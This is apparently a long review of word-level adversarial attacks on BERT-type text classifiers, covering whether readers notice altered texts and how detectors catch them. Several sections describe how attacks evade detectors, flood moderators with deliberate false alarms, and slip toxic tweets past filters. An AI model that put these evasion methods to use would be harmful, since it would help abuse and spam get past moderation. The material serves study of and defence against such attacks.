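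In one pair, the original text contained the phrase "skirmishes for power waged among victims and predators". TextFooler changed this to "the intermingled for power waged among victims and predators", while the constrained attack changed it to "the struggles for power realized with victims and predators". All five workers who compared the two altered versions thought the constrained attack's looked more human.

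In 18 of the 23 pairs, most workers preferred the constrained version; in the other five, most preferred TextFooler's. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. When workers rated the texts separately, the average rating fell from 2.61 for TextFooler's versions to 2.26 for the constrained ones, which is about the average for TextFooler's texts overall. The constraint therefore made some of the attack's worst texts about as good as its typical ones.

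The experiment measured only how human the texts looked, not whether readers thought the new versions kept the original meaning or label. BAE's results in the 2023 survey show that a less suspicious text may be less likely to keep its original label. The predictor also requires the number of changed words, which an attacker knows but a moderator who sees only the finished review does not.

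## What gives an altered text away?

Morris and colleagues print a short film review, "Great character interaction", that TextFooler changed to "Gargantuan character interaction". The swap changed BERT's label from positive to negative, and the researchers list the new version as one that looks tampered with. "Gargantuan" is a rare word, it has the wrong sense here, and it replaces the only word that gives the reviewer's opinion. Researchers have counted how often such faults occur in altered texts, but they have rarely varied one fault at a time to test which ones make readers suspicious, so the link between a fault and suspicion is often an inference.

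### A search without a reader

An attack program chooses words by their effect on the target model's score, not on a reader. When a stilted word and a natural one both meet its constraints, it usually picks whichever lowers the correct label's score more, even if that is the stilted one.

Hauser and colleagues measured one effect of this by checking which label's training texts used each word most, relative to the texts' length. In restaurant reviews, 73% of the words that TextFooler replaced were most common in texts with the correct label, but only 45% of the replacements were. In news stories, which have four possible topics, the share fell from 67% to 25%. TextFooler therefore tends to replace words typical of the correct label with words that are not.

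This doesn't show that readers mind. In the closest thing to a direct test, an experiment by Tonni and colleagues, workers usually preferred TextFooler's versions when the attack had to avoid a high predicted suspicion rating.

Evidence from human attackers is less clear. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, the attackers could read their own changes, yet raters did not find their texts significantly more natural than the programs' texts. Successful texts from TextFooler, one of the programs, lost 0.13 standard deviations more naturalness than people's did, with an uncertainty range from 0.41 less to 0.67 more. The study could therefore have missed a moderate advantage for people.

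### Neighbours that don't fit

"Great" can mean "very good" or "very large", and its embedding covers both senses, so "gargantuan" can be a close neighbour even when the writer meant "very good". Even to describe size, "gargantuan" would be an odd choice here, because people use it more for meals and buildings than for interactions. The part-of-speech filter allows the swap because both words are adjectives, and the review is too short for TextAttack's sentence check to apply.

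*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) prints several altered versions of a review of a Mel Gibson film. Two of them replace words with embedding neighbours, and both describe a "needy script", presumably in place of a poor one. In one, the story is "righteous vain with flaws", where other versions have "just". Both versions also turn "a fan" into "a admirer". The program changed only the noun, but this made the article before it wrong. That may be one reason readers who suspect a text often mark words that nobody altered.

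Hauser and colleagues found some evidence that context exposes bad synonyms. Workers rated how similar the original and replacement words were in meaning, seeing some pairs alone and others in a text fragment. Swaps made by PWWS averaged 3.83 out of 7 alone and 2.70 in context, while those made by TextFooler fell only from 3.88 to 3.47. The two conditions used different samples of 100 pairs, and the ratings measured meaning rather than suspicion.

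Changed names can give a text away to anyone who knows the real ones. One version of the Gibson review calls the actor "David Gibson", and Dyrmishi and colleagues print an altered fake-news story that mentions "Donald Hobo". They argue that such names would make the story ineffective, but they did not test this claim on readers.

### Rarer words

Attack programs usually replace common words with rare ones. Hauser and colleagues counted how often each word had appeared in the target model's training data. The table gives the median count for the original words, then for their replacements.

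| Attack | Restaurant reviews | News |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4,240 → 19 | 736 → 18 |
| PWWS | 5,715 → 13 | 889 → 24 |
| BAE | 4,601 → 44 | 617 → 4 |
| BERT-Attack | 4,521 → 3,398 | 585 → 344 |

Most words in any vocabulary are rare, so most neighbours of a common word are rarer than it is. The model also has few training examples that show how a rare word relates to the label. BERT-Attack is the exception, and Hauser and colleagues suggest that its loose constraints let it find effective replacements among common words.

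People rely less on rare words than programs do. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) analysed the film reviews from the 2021 study that crowd workers and four programs had altered without changing the sentiment. For each swap, they compared the natural logarithms of the two words' frequencies, subtracting the new word's from the old word's. An average difference of 2.5 means that the replacement was typically about 12 (e^2.5) times rarer. They also measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two words' embeddings.

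| Attacker | Fall in log frequency | Times rarer | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| Genetic | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.44 |
| BAE | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.69 |
| Particle swarm with sememes | 2.4 | 11.0 | 0.66 |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.57 |

People's replacements were also rarer on average than the original words, but the gap was much smaller than for the programs' replacements. They were closer in meaning to the originals than those of every program except the genetic attack, at least by this measure. The distances are useful only for comparing attackers. TextFooler's minimum similarity of 0.5 should keep its distances at or below 0.5, so its average of 0.57 suggests that the analysis used different embeddings from the attack.

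A replacement word can be about as common as the original and still reverse its meaning. One of the workers' swaps with the smallest difference in frequency was "great" for "bad". The data also come from only 170 reviews of one kind, and the workers could see which words influenced the classifier most.

Two results suggest that rare words are not the only reason readers suspect a text. People who altered texts used more common words than the programs did, but raters did not find their texts significantly more natural. BERT-Attack's replacement words in restaurant reviews were nearly as common as the originals, yet participants in the 2023 survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected its texts slightly more often than TextFooler's.

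BAE sometimes inserts one of BERT's word fragments into the text as if it were a whole word. Mozes and colleagues list "inger" in place of "earlier" and "eses" in place of "guess". Such fragments could help explain BAE's high suspicion ratings on the five-point scale, but not its low suspicion rate in the 2023 survey.

### How readers react to an unexpected word

An odd word might stand out because people read a word more slowly when the context makes it less predictable. In an example from *Causality and signalling of garden-path sentences*, people read "shark" faster after "The coast guard had warned that someone had seen a" than after "The zoo keeper explained that the lifespan of a". The word is the same in both sentences, so its length and rarity can't explain the difference. According to the review *Prediction in reading*, Ehrlich and Rayner used this design in the first of two early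 eye-movement experiments, and in the second they put two different words in the same context.

Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, where P is the probability of the word given the text before it:

surprisal = −ln P(word | context)

Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, analysed more than 2.2 million measurements from six collections of English reading data. They estimated surprisal with several language models and found that reading time rose roughly linearly with surprisal. A tenfold drop in a word's probability raises its surprisal by 2.3, so a drop from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 adds about as much reading time as a drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

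Shain and colleagues found that reading time keeps rising as words become less probable, even below a probability of about 2%. Among words that readers would hardly ever predict, a very strange one still takes longer to read than a mildly strange one. This is evidence against a rival theory, that readers save time by preparing for words they expect. If that were the main effect, reading time would barely change below 2%, because readers would not have prepared for such unlikely words.

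Surprising words delay readers only briefly. In *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, the most surprising word in the material took about 118 milliseconds longer to read than the least surprising one, all else being equal. The effect shrank when participants also had to do a memory task, so distracted readers may react less to an odd word.

*One page of text* found that a word's rarity slowed readers more when they were checking for spelling mistakes than when they were reading normally. The suspicion surveys similarly told people to look for alterations, which may have drawn extra attention to words like "gargantuan".

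None of these reading studies asked whether participants suspected tampering. Readers may slow down at an unusual word but attribute it to the writer's large vocabulary.

### Words that carry the point

An attack that starts with the words that most influence the model will often change words that readers care about too. In a film review, "great" affects a sentiment classifier's output because it expresses the reviewer's opinion, and readers look to it for the same reason. An odd replacement for "the" or "film" might attract less attention.

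The evidence for this is thin. Mozes and colleagues checked replaced words against a list of words that express sentiment. Depending on the attacker, only 16.5% to 22.9% were on the list, with human attackers the highest, so most replaced words had no obvious connection with the reviewer's opinion. BAE also tended to remove sentiment without restoring it. Only 4.3% of the words it inserted were on the list, compared with 20.7% of the words people inserted. This could leave a reader unsure what the reviewer thought, and readers in the 2023 survey suspected unclear texts far more often than clear ones.

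The position of a change may also affect whether readers notice it. Both people and two of the algorithms, TextFooler and the particle-swarm attack, changed words near the beginning and end of a review more often than in the middle, while BAE and the genetic attack spread their changes evenly. Reviewers often give their verdict in the opening or closing lines, but none of these studies tracked where readers looked.

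### Several changes add up

A reader may miss one odd word but notice another. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each altered word has an independent 20% chance of being noticed. The chance that a reader notices at least one of k changes is

1 − 0.8ᵏ

This gives 20% for one change, 59% for four and 93% for twelve. TextFooler changes about 6% of the words in a long film review, or about twelve words. Most attacks change more than two words. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on training texts, it changed only one or two words in 26% of the altered restaurant reviews and 11% of the altered news stories.

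The 20% figure is invented, but readers do react to the number of changes. In the 2021 study, the share of words replaced had a correlation of −0.31 with the naturalness rating, so it accounts for about a tenth of the variation in those ratings. The formula also roughly fits the 2023 survey, where larger perturbations made readers more suspicious but no more likely to locate any given altered word.

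In the 2021 study, the original "dullest movies" review scored 4.5 out of 5 for naturalness. TextFooler's version, which changed only "dullest" in the printed excerpt, scored 4.0. The genetic attack's version scored 1.5. It changed four words in the excerpt, producing "big naming stars" and "the dullest cinema i ve always observed". The ratings cover the full reviews, which may contain other changes.

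Real changes are not independent. A second strange word can make a reader reconsider the first, so suspicion would grow faster than the formula predicts. Several changes in one phrase may look like a single mistake, so suspicion would grow more slowly.

### Typos that readers see and excuse

A misspelling also slows readers down, and how much depends on which letters change. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006), 30 students read 80 sentences with letters swapped in about 40% of the words.

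| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | could not solve the problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | cuold not slove the probelm | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | coudl not sloev the problme | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | oculd not oslve the rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, though half of them said they had not understood a few words. Replacing letters slows readers much more than swapping them. In an earlier experiment that Rayner and colleagues describe, reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced inner ones, as in "pncblem" for "problem", and quadrupled when dissimilar letters replaced the first ones, as in "fyoblem".

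A classifier with a dictionary of whole words treats nearly all misspellings alike. An attacker could therefore choose the misspelling that is easiest to read, such as "herat" instead of "xqart" for "heart", without reducing the effect on the model.

Readers sometimes miss such errors. An explainer by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge notes that people often don't notice reordered letters inside words. *The science of word recognition* (Larson, 2005) describes experiments in which readers missed 13% of misspellings that kept a word's outline, such as "tesf" for "test". That was about twice the rate for misspellings that changed the outline, such as "tesc". The cause may be letter similarity rather than outline, since "f" also looks more like "t" than "c" does.

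Proofreaders are better at finding misspellings than wrong words. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 adults passages of about 350 words, each with 24 errors, and seven minutes to correct each passage. When the errors were not marked, they corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the errors of meaning, such as "moon" for "sun". A reader can recognise "graeter" as wrong from the word alone, but has to understand the sentence to see that "moon" is wrong. Shafto cites earlier findings that background noise makes it harder to detect errors of meaning but not spelling errors.

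Word-swap attacks resemble the errors of meaning because both use correctly spelled words. On this evidence, you'd expect readers to miss them more often than typos. But the comparison is loose because many of TextFooler's replacements are uncommon words, unlike "moon".

Readers can notice an error without suspecting that a computer made it. They may excuse a misspelling as a typo, but people don't type a word like "gargantuan" by accident, so you'd expect misspellings to arouse less suspicion than strange synonyms.

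The ratings collected by Tonni and colleagues suggest the opposite. On their scale from 1 to 5, misspelled reviews averaged 2.55 and TextFooler's averaged 2.24. Misspellings may have been easier to see, as they were for Shafto's proofreaders, and this may have outweighed how easy they are to excuse. The attack could also misspell up to half the words in a review, which may be too many to pass as carelessness. The workers also knew that an algorithm had altered some of the texts, so they had another explanation for any errors. Nobody has separated these possibilities by showing readers the same reviews with one, two or five misspellings. The average for misspelled reviews was still on the human side of the scale, so the workers did excuse many of the typos.

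### Changes that leave few traces

Some alterations avoid most of these problems. For example, readers can't see that a letter has been replaced with a look-alike character if the two look identical in the font.

Changing a single word ending, as in "Skip the films", can be almost as hard to spot. It adds no rare word or word used in the wrong sense, and a reader who noticed the "s" would probably think it was a mistake. TFAdjusted often makes such changes, which may help explain why workers found its texts harder to identify than TextFooler's.

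Changing a word's ending works only if the new ending suits the sentence. In the grammar check by Morris and colleagues, errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328 after the attacks, and errors like "want to knew" rose from 2 to 123. Fluent speakers rarely make these mistakes, though learners of English do. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* found that people reading everyday texts paid more attention to some kinds of grammar error than to others, so the effect of a wrong ending probably depends on the kind of error it creates.

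A fluent paraphrase should be the hardest alteration to notice, because a language model writing one tends to choose words that are likely in their context. This keeps surprisal low, and no single word looks strange in an otherwise ordinary sentence. A reader would have to notice something broader, such as an overly formal tone in a casual review. This prediction comes from research on reading, and the suspicion surveys didn't test it because they covered only word swaps and misspellings.

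## Can software detect altered text?

A detector scores each incoming text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Unlike a reader, it can run the classifier on several versions of a text and compare the results. This helps because an attack program usually stops editing as soon as the label changes, so the classifier often rates the new label only slightly above the old one. Undoing a change or two may then bring the old label back.

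A looser threshold catches more altered texts but also flags more clean ones, so researchers often compare detectors by the share of altered texts they catch when they wrongly flag 10% of clean ones. Another common measure is AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen altered text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

### Replacing rare words with common ones

Attack programs tend to put rare words in place of common ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, built a detector that tries to reverse these swaps. It counts how often each word appears in the classifier's training data and treats a word as rare if the logarithm of its count is below a limit δ. For each rare word in a text X, it finds the most common word among the dictionary synonyms and nearest embedding neighbours, and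 makes the swap if that word is more common than the original. Call the result X′. If y is the label that the classifier gives X, and f_y is its score for that label, the detector flags X when

f_y(X) − f_y(X′) > γ

The researchers set γ so that the detector flagged at most 10% of a separate set of clean reviews.

In one example, the genetic attack changed "first good then bothersome" to "first good then galling", which RoBERTa rated 88.7% positive. The detector replaced "galling" with "annoying", and RoBERTa then rated the phrase 91.3% negative. The positive score had fallen by 80 percentage points, so the detector flagged the text.

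The method can also damage clean text. In one unaltered review, the detector changed the skateboarder's name in "a tony hawk skating video" to "kevin pitch" and changed "shore techno" to "sea music". These changes lowered the score for "negative" from 0.836 to 0.343, which caused a false alarm. In another review, the detector missed a genetic attack that had changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings". "Ancient" appears about 160 times in the training reviews, too often to count as rare, so the detector changed nothing.

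On long film reviews, the detector caught 81.5% of the texts altered by the genetic attack and 76.4% of those altered by PWWS, the attack that uses dictionary synonyms, with a false-alarm rate of 9.3%. On short film reviews, it caught 57.0% and 65.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 11.4%. Attackers could avoid rare words, but in a preliminary test by Mozes and colleagues, attacks were much less successful when limited to replacements as common as the original words.

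### Surprise and density

A detector can also check whether the wording as a whole is improbable. If s₁, …, sₙ are the surprisals of a text's tokens under a language model, then

perplexity = exp((s₁ + … + sₙ) / n)

If every word in a ten-word review has a surprisal of 4, the review's perplexity is about 55. Replacing one word with another whose surprisal is 12 raises the average surprisal to 4.8 and the perplexity to about 122. In a 160-word review, the same swap raises the perplexity only to about 57, because the average covers more words.

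Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested whether perplexity, measured with GPT-2, could reveal altered text. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, this method caught 75.7% of news stories altered by TextFooler, 48.7% of long film reviews and 31.7% of short ones, though you'd expect the short reviews to be the easiest. They were probably harder because one unusual name or joke can also give a short genuine review a high perplexity.

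Their own detector examines the classifier's internal representation instead. Just before its output layer, BERT represents a text as 768 numbers. Yoo and colleagues computed these for the training texts, compressed them to 100 numbers per text, and fitted a bell-shaped distribution for each label. They fitted it to the most tightly clustered half or so of the texts, so that a few odd ones would not stretch it. A new text with the numbers z lies at a squared distance

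d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

from the centre μ of a label's distribution, where Σ describes how much the numbers vary, separately and together. The larger d² is, the fewer training texts lie nearby, and the detector flags texts in such sparse regions. If the numbers vary independently, d² is the sum of their squared deviations, each divided by the square of its usual spread. A deviation of 1 adds only 1 to the total if the usual spread is 1, but adds 100 if the usual spread is 0.1.

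The density detector needs no altered texts for training, but it needs access to the classifier's internal numbers. It had the highest AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and target model. On long film reviews, it caught 96.6% of the texts TextFooler had altered, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. On short reviews, with a median length of 16 words, it caught 66.1%.

### Counting votes among altered copies

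A detector can also classify slightly changed copies of a text and count the labels they get, as the certified defence SAFER does. If many copies get a different label from the text itself, the text's label is unstable.

VoteTRANS, a detector from 2023, applies this idea to synonym swaps and needs only the classifier's labels. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *RTD-Guard* that the number of queries it makes grows with the number of words multiplied by the number of changes tried for each, so long texts require many queries.

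*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, RoBERTa, to choose the replacements. The program hides each word in turn, has RoBERTa fill the gap in three ways, and classifies the resulting copies. The score is the share of copies whose label differs from that of the text being tested, and it is near zero for most unaltered texts. A seven-word review yields 21 copies, so if nine get a different label, the score is 9/21, or 0.43.

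The method also works on misspellings, since RoBERTa usually replaces a misspelled word with a real one. In tests with a BERT news classifier, the method's detection accuracy was 98.3% on TextFooler's texts, 95.0% on TextBugger's and 93.8% on DeepWordBug's, each mixed with an equal number of clean texts. Zhang and colleagues left frequency-guided substitution out of the misspelling tests because it struggles to find synonyms for misspelled words.

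A review of 160 words requires 480 copies. Another version uses the classifier's gradients to skip the 70% of words that matter least, which cuts the number of copies to 144 with little loss of accuracy in most tests.

### Measuring how far the embedding moves

In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) measure the change in the text's embedding instead of waiting for the label to change. Their detector first uses gradients to find the 20 words that most influence the classifier. It then masks each of these words separately and computes

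s = 1 − cos(e, e′)

where e is the embedding of the full text and e′ the embedding with that word masked. The classifier itself supplies both embeddings. In their illustration, an attack changes "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Masking "film" gives s = 0.010 and masking "severely" gives 0.012, but masking "terrible" gives 0.028. In the original sentence, masking "awful" gives 0.014.

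Finally, a small recurrent network takes the values of s and the words' importance scores, in the order of the text, and predicts whether an attack has altered the text. Tuck and Verma trained this network on 5,000 texts, half of them altered, for each combination of dataset, attack and target model. The table shows its accuracy on 1,000 test texts, first with RoBERTa as the target model and then with DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind.

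| Attack | News | Long film reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 89.5%, 89.7% | 95.8%, 96.8% | 92.7%, 93.1% |
| TextFooler | 88.7%, 88.4% | 91.9%, 85.9% | 89.9%, 91.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 84.5%, 83.9% | 84.5%, 75.5% | 83.6%, 87.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy is over 85%. The average of the 18 results is 88.5%, but five of the six results for BERT-Attack are below 85%. An older detector did better on the film and restaurant reviews altered by BERT-Attack. That detector measures how steeply the classifier's loss rises when the text's embedding shifts slightly.

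It is also less certain why the method works than how accurate it is. Masking a word chosen by gradient moved the embedding about twice as far in altered texts as in clean ones, an average of 0.028 against 0.014. But the ratio was nearly the same when the researchers masked random words. This suggests that the whole representation of an altered text is less stable, not only the part that depends on the replaced words. Choosing words by gradient still made the detector more accurate, especially against word swaps.

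A detector trained on one attack often worked on another. After training on TextFooler's texts, it scored an F1 of 0.915 on DeepWordBug's misspellings. F1 combines the share of altered texts the detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. But when the detector was trained on misspellings and tested on BERT-Attack, its F1 was only 0.649. A defender who trains a detector on the wrong attack could therefore miss many altered texts.

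With 20 masked words, the method runs the classifier 21 times and computes gradients once. Masking only five words kept over 98% of the performance. Tuck and Verma did not test TFAdjusted, the stricter variant of TextFooler.

### Using a model trained to spot replacements

Many companies rent a classifier through an online service, where they cannot see its gradients or internal numbers and may pay for every query. Zhu and colleagues designed RTD-Guard for this situation. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained on a task similar to detecting word swaps. A generator model replaces about 15% of the tokens in ordinary sentences with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learns to tell which tokens are replacements. RTD-Guard uses the trained model unchanged, without training it on examples of attacks.

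For each token, ELECTRA estimates the probability that it is a replacement. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens and queries the classifier twice, once with the original text x and once with the masked text x′. If c is the label for x, the score is

S = (f_c(x) − f_c(x′))²

The default threshold is 0.09, so the detector flags a text if its confidence changes by more than 0.3.

One of the printed examples is a news story about an e-mail scam, which BERT labelled "Sci/Tech" with a confidence of 0.97. An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT then labelled it "World" with a confidence of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", as well as an unaltered "chief" elsewhere in the story. With those words masked, BERT labelled the story "Sci/Tech" with a confidence of 0.96, leaving at most 0.04 for "World". The score was therefore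 at least (0.54 − 0.04)² = 0.25, well above the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues ran several detectors on the texts that Yoo and colleagues released. The table shows hit rates against a BERT classifier at a false-alarm rate of 10%, first for news and then for long film reviews. The last column gives the time for 2,444 news texts.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
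| Perplexity | 69.5%, 43.9% | 66.2%, 33.3% | 23.0%, 23.7% | 31.4%, 24.6% | 123.1 |
| Frequency-guided | 82.4%, 84.6% | 91.0%, 88.2% | 65.0%, 62.1% | 64.1%, 72.6% | 78.3 |
| Density | 95.8%, 96.6% | 89.7%, 88.2% | 89.6%, 93.1% | 92.2%, 98.7% | 63.9 |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5%, 98.5% | 98.1%, 98.1% | 98.1%, 98.0% | 100%, 96.3% | 35.3 |

RTD-Guard's AUC was between 96.5% and 98.9% on these two datasets and a third one, of restaurant reviews. Detectors based on perplexity and word frequency were much weaker against BAE and TFAdjusted, which choose less conspicuous words, but the density detector and RTD-Guard were not. The figures for TFAdjusted may be less certain, because that attack rarely succeeds and so produces few texts to test. On short film reviews, it fooled the classifier only about 80 times in 1,700 attempts, and Yoo and colleagues left it out.

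Masking suspicious words has an advantage over masking important ones. In a clean review, the most important words are often those that express the verdict, such as "excellent", and masking several of them changes the classifier's answer. The tokens that ELECTRA rates as least natural in clean text are usually names and other rare terms, which matter less to the label. When Zhu and colleagues masked more words, a gradient-guided detector raised more false alarms, while RTD-Guard stayed stable or improved.

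They did not test misspellings, arguing that spell checkers often filter them out. They also did not test very short reviews, where the earlier detectors did worst. The method needs a version of ELECTRA for each language.

### Rare attacks and informed attackers

These tests mostly use roughly equal numbers of altered and clean texts. If only 1% of texts were altered, a detector that catches 97.5% of them and wrongly flags 10% of clean texts would raise about ten false alarms for each real attack. About 9% of its flags would be correct, compared with 3% for readers in the 2023 survey.

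A stricter threshold would help more than a slightly higher hit rate. With its threshold set to give a false-alarm rate of 1% or 5%, frequency-guided substitution caught 33.6% to 90.0% of altered long film reviews, depending on the attack and the threshold. Even at the lowest of these hit rates, with a 1% false-alarm rate, about a quarter of the flags would be correct. The figures reported for RTD-Guard do not include its hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

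The tests also leave out failed attacks, so the published hit rates do not cover them. Real attackers may send texts they could not test against the classifier first, and some of these will not change the label. A detector that relies on the wrong label being unstable may miss these texts. Missing them does less harm, since the classifier still labels them correctly.

The attackers in most of these tests do not know about the detector. Yoo and colleagues tested an attacker who does, and who keeps changing words after the label flips until the text looks more typical of the wrong label. On long film reviews, the density detector's AUC fell from 97.7% to 94.7% for TextFooler against BERT, and from 97.2% to 92.0% for PWWS against RoBERTa. The perplexity and frequency-guided substitution detectors improved slightly because the attacker had to change more words. Briefly retraining the classifier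 on 80 altered texts from earlier attacks recovered part of the loss.

An attacker who could see all the model's parameters could evade the density detector. The resulting texts had more grammar errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals. Yoo and colleagues conclude that human inspectors would notice such texts, but they based this on software measurements, not tests with readers.

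Zhu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about RTD-Guard. Because ELECTRA is publicly available, such an attacker could check in advance which words it flags. The detectors described here were tested only on misspellings and word swaps. A fluent rewrite of a whole message may contain no word that looks out of place, so these results are weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch rewrites by large language models.

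### Deliberate false alarms

Attackers may also try to make a detector useless. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) altered texts so that the detector raised an alarm while the classifier still gave the correct label. A moderator who checks such an alarm finds that the classifier was right. After enough of these alarms, the moderator may ignore the detector, or the company may switch it off.

The study covered three detectors, including frequency-guided substitution, and four datasets. The detectors' accuracy, averaged over the classifiers for each dataset, fell by between 20 and 71 percentage points. Accuracy fell most for frequency-guided substitution, and short texts were more vulnerable than long ones. Rusert counts alarms on these texts as errors because the texts did not fool the classifier. But a program had altered them, so a detector meant to find any tampering would have been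 right to flag them.

A simple check of the classifier's confidence repaired much of the damage, since ordinary attacks tend to leave that confidence low and RedHerring does not. On news texts, a confidence cutoff of about 90% raised the accuracy of frequency-guided substitution from 34.9% to 82.6% on RedHerring's texts, but lowered it from 96.8% to 88.9% on PWWS's texts. The check may also help an attacker who makes the classifier very confident in the wrong label, like the informed attacker that Yoo and colleagues tested. Retraining a detector on RedHerring's texts helped much less than the check did.

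### Do software and readers flag the same texts?

Readers have mostly judged short texts, so the fairest comparison is with the detectors' results on short film reviews. The table shows the detectors' AUC and the equivalent figures for readers.

| Judge | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|
| Density detector | 88% | 81% |
| Frequency-guided substitution | 74% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 73% | 67% |
| Readers, yes-or-no survey, 2023 | 70% | 65% |
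| Readers, five-point ratings, 2025 | 54% | 63% |

The density detector did clearly better than readers, while perplexity did about as well as the readers in the 2023 survey. The comparison is rough because the texts and target models differed, the survey also included short restaurant reviews, and the readers had no access to the classifier.

Software and readers can get similar scores while flagging different texts. If each catches 60 of the same 100 altered texts, the overlap could be anywhere from 20 to 60 texts. None of these detector studies measured it. Rusert had three people judge 120 texts, and they agreed with the detector on 41% of the texts altered by RedHerring, 67% of those altered by PWWS and 87% of the unaltered ones. But they could see the labels from the detector and the classifier, so the test measured whether they trusted the detector, not whether they would have suspected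 the same texts on their own.

Readers and software may differ in which altered texts they detect more easily. Readers found TFAdjusted's texts harder to identify than TextFooler's, but the density detector caught slightly more of TFAdjusted's texts on long film reviews. In the 2023 survey, readers suspected BERT-Attack's texts a little more often than TextFooler's, but Guided Perturbation Sensitivity was less accurate on BERT-Attack in all six comparisons.

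Several of the detectors also depend on the classifier's behavior, which readers never see. A detector that measures changes in confidence will ignore a strange word that has no effect on the classifier, though a reader may find the word suspicious. The same detector may flag a genuine review with mixed opinions because the classifier was undecided, even if the wording is ordinary. Perplexity depends only on the wording, so a detector based on it should flag more of the text that readers find suspicious. Running all of these detectors on the 3,015 sentences that workers rated for Tonni and colleagues would test this.

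## Does it matter whether people notice?

An altered message may get past a filter but then seem odd to its recipient, and researchers disagree about whether this makes the attack harmless. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news, hate speech, spam and phishing ultimately target people, so an altered text has to get past readers as well as software. In their view, a text poses no relevant threat if readers miss the intended meaning or suspect that a computer produced it.

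Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) took the opposite view a year earlier in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* Someone who posts an insult wants the filter to pass it and other users to understand it. The insult still works even if everyone can see that the writer altered the spelling.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because both require the altered text to keep its harmful meaning. Chen and colleagues give an attacker three main goals: fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries. They treat small changes and fluent wording as secondary goals, which an attacker should sacrifice only when they conflict with the main ones. They also accept that spam and fake news work better when they look natural. The two groups still disagree about whether suspicion alone defeats an attack.

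### Crude edits against a toxicity filter

Chen and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers trained to detect misinformation, fake reviews, toxic comments, spam and sensitive information. They compared published attacks with their own program, ROCKET, which imitates the crude edits they had seen on social media. All the attacks had access only to the classifier's labels. For fake reviews and toxic comments, three people rated how well altered texts kept the harmful meaning, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (fully).

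The table shows results for hateful and offensive tweets, but the ratings also cover a second set of toxic comments. The last column gives the share of successful attacks caught by frequency-guided substitution, the detector that replaces rare words with common ones.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Queries per text | Harmful meaning kept (0–2) | Caught by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 | 86.0% |
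| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 | 89.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 | 33.5% |
| Particle swarm with sememes | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 | 83.2% |
| DeepWordBug, fewer edits | 56.4% | 21 | 1.45 | 12.5% |
| DeepWordBug, more edits | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 | 1.4% |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 | 30.0% |

ROCKET's average of 1.98 means that at least 98% of its texts received the full score, while BERT-Attack's average of 0.35 means that at most 17.5% did. If these shares hold for the tweets, at least 71% of ROCKET's attempts got the full abuse past the filter, compared with at most 10% of BERT-Attack's.

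Any reader would have noticed ROCKET's changes. The tweets averaged about 14 words, but the altered versions differed from the originals by an average Levenshtein distance of 1,083 characters and had 45 more grammar errors per tweet. Perplexity nevertheless fell by about 98%, probably because ROCKET adds repetitive filler that a language model can easily predict. An automatic fluency measure based on perplexity would therefore have rated these texts as more natural than the originals.

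The detector's poor results are weak evidence about defences in general, because its designers built it for word swaps. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that spelling and grammar checkers can reverse many character edits. Chen and colleagues did not test that kind of defence, and they attacked only one type of classifier.

### Stating the attacker's aim first

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, offer a way to settle such disputes case by case. They write mainly about images, but their questions apply equally to text. What does the attacker want, what does the attacker know about the system, and can the defender respond to earlier attacks? They also ask what the attacker is free to submit, and distinguish five possibilities:

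- an indistinguishable change, where people cannot tell the altered version from a given original;
- a content-preserving change, which may be obvious but must keep the content of a given original;
- a non-suspicious input, which can be anything that people would take for genuine;
- a content-constrained input, which can be anything that carries a certain kind of content, such as an advertisement;
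- an unconstrained input, which can be anything at all.

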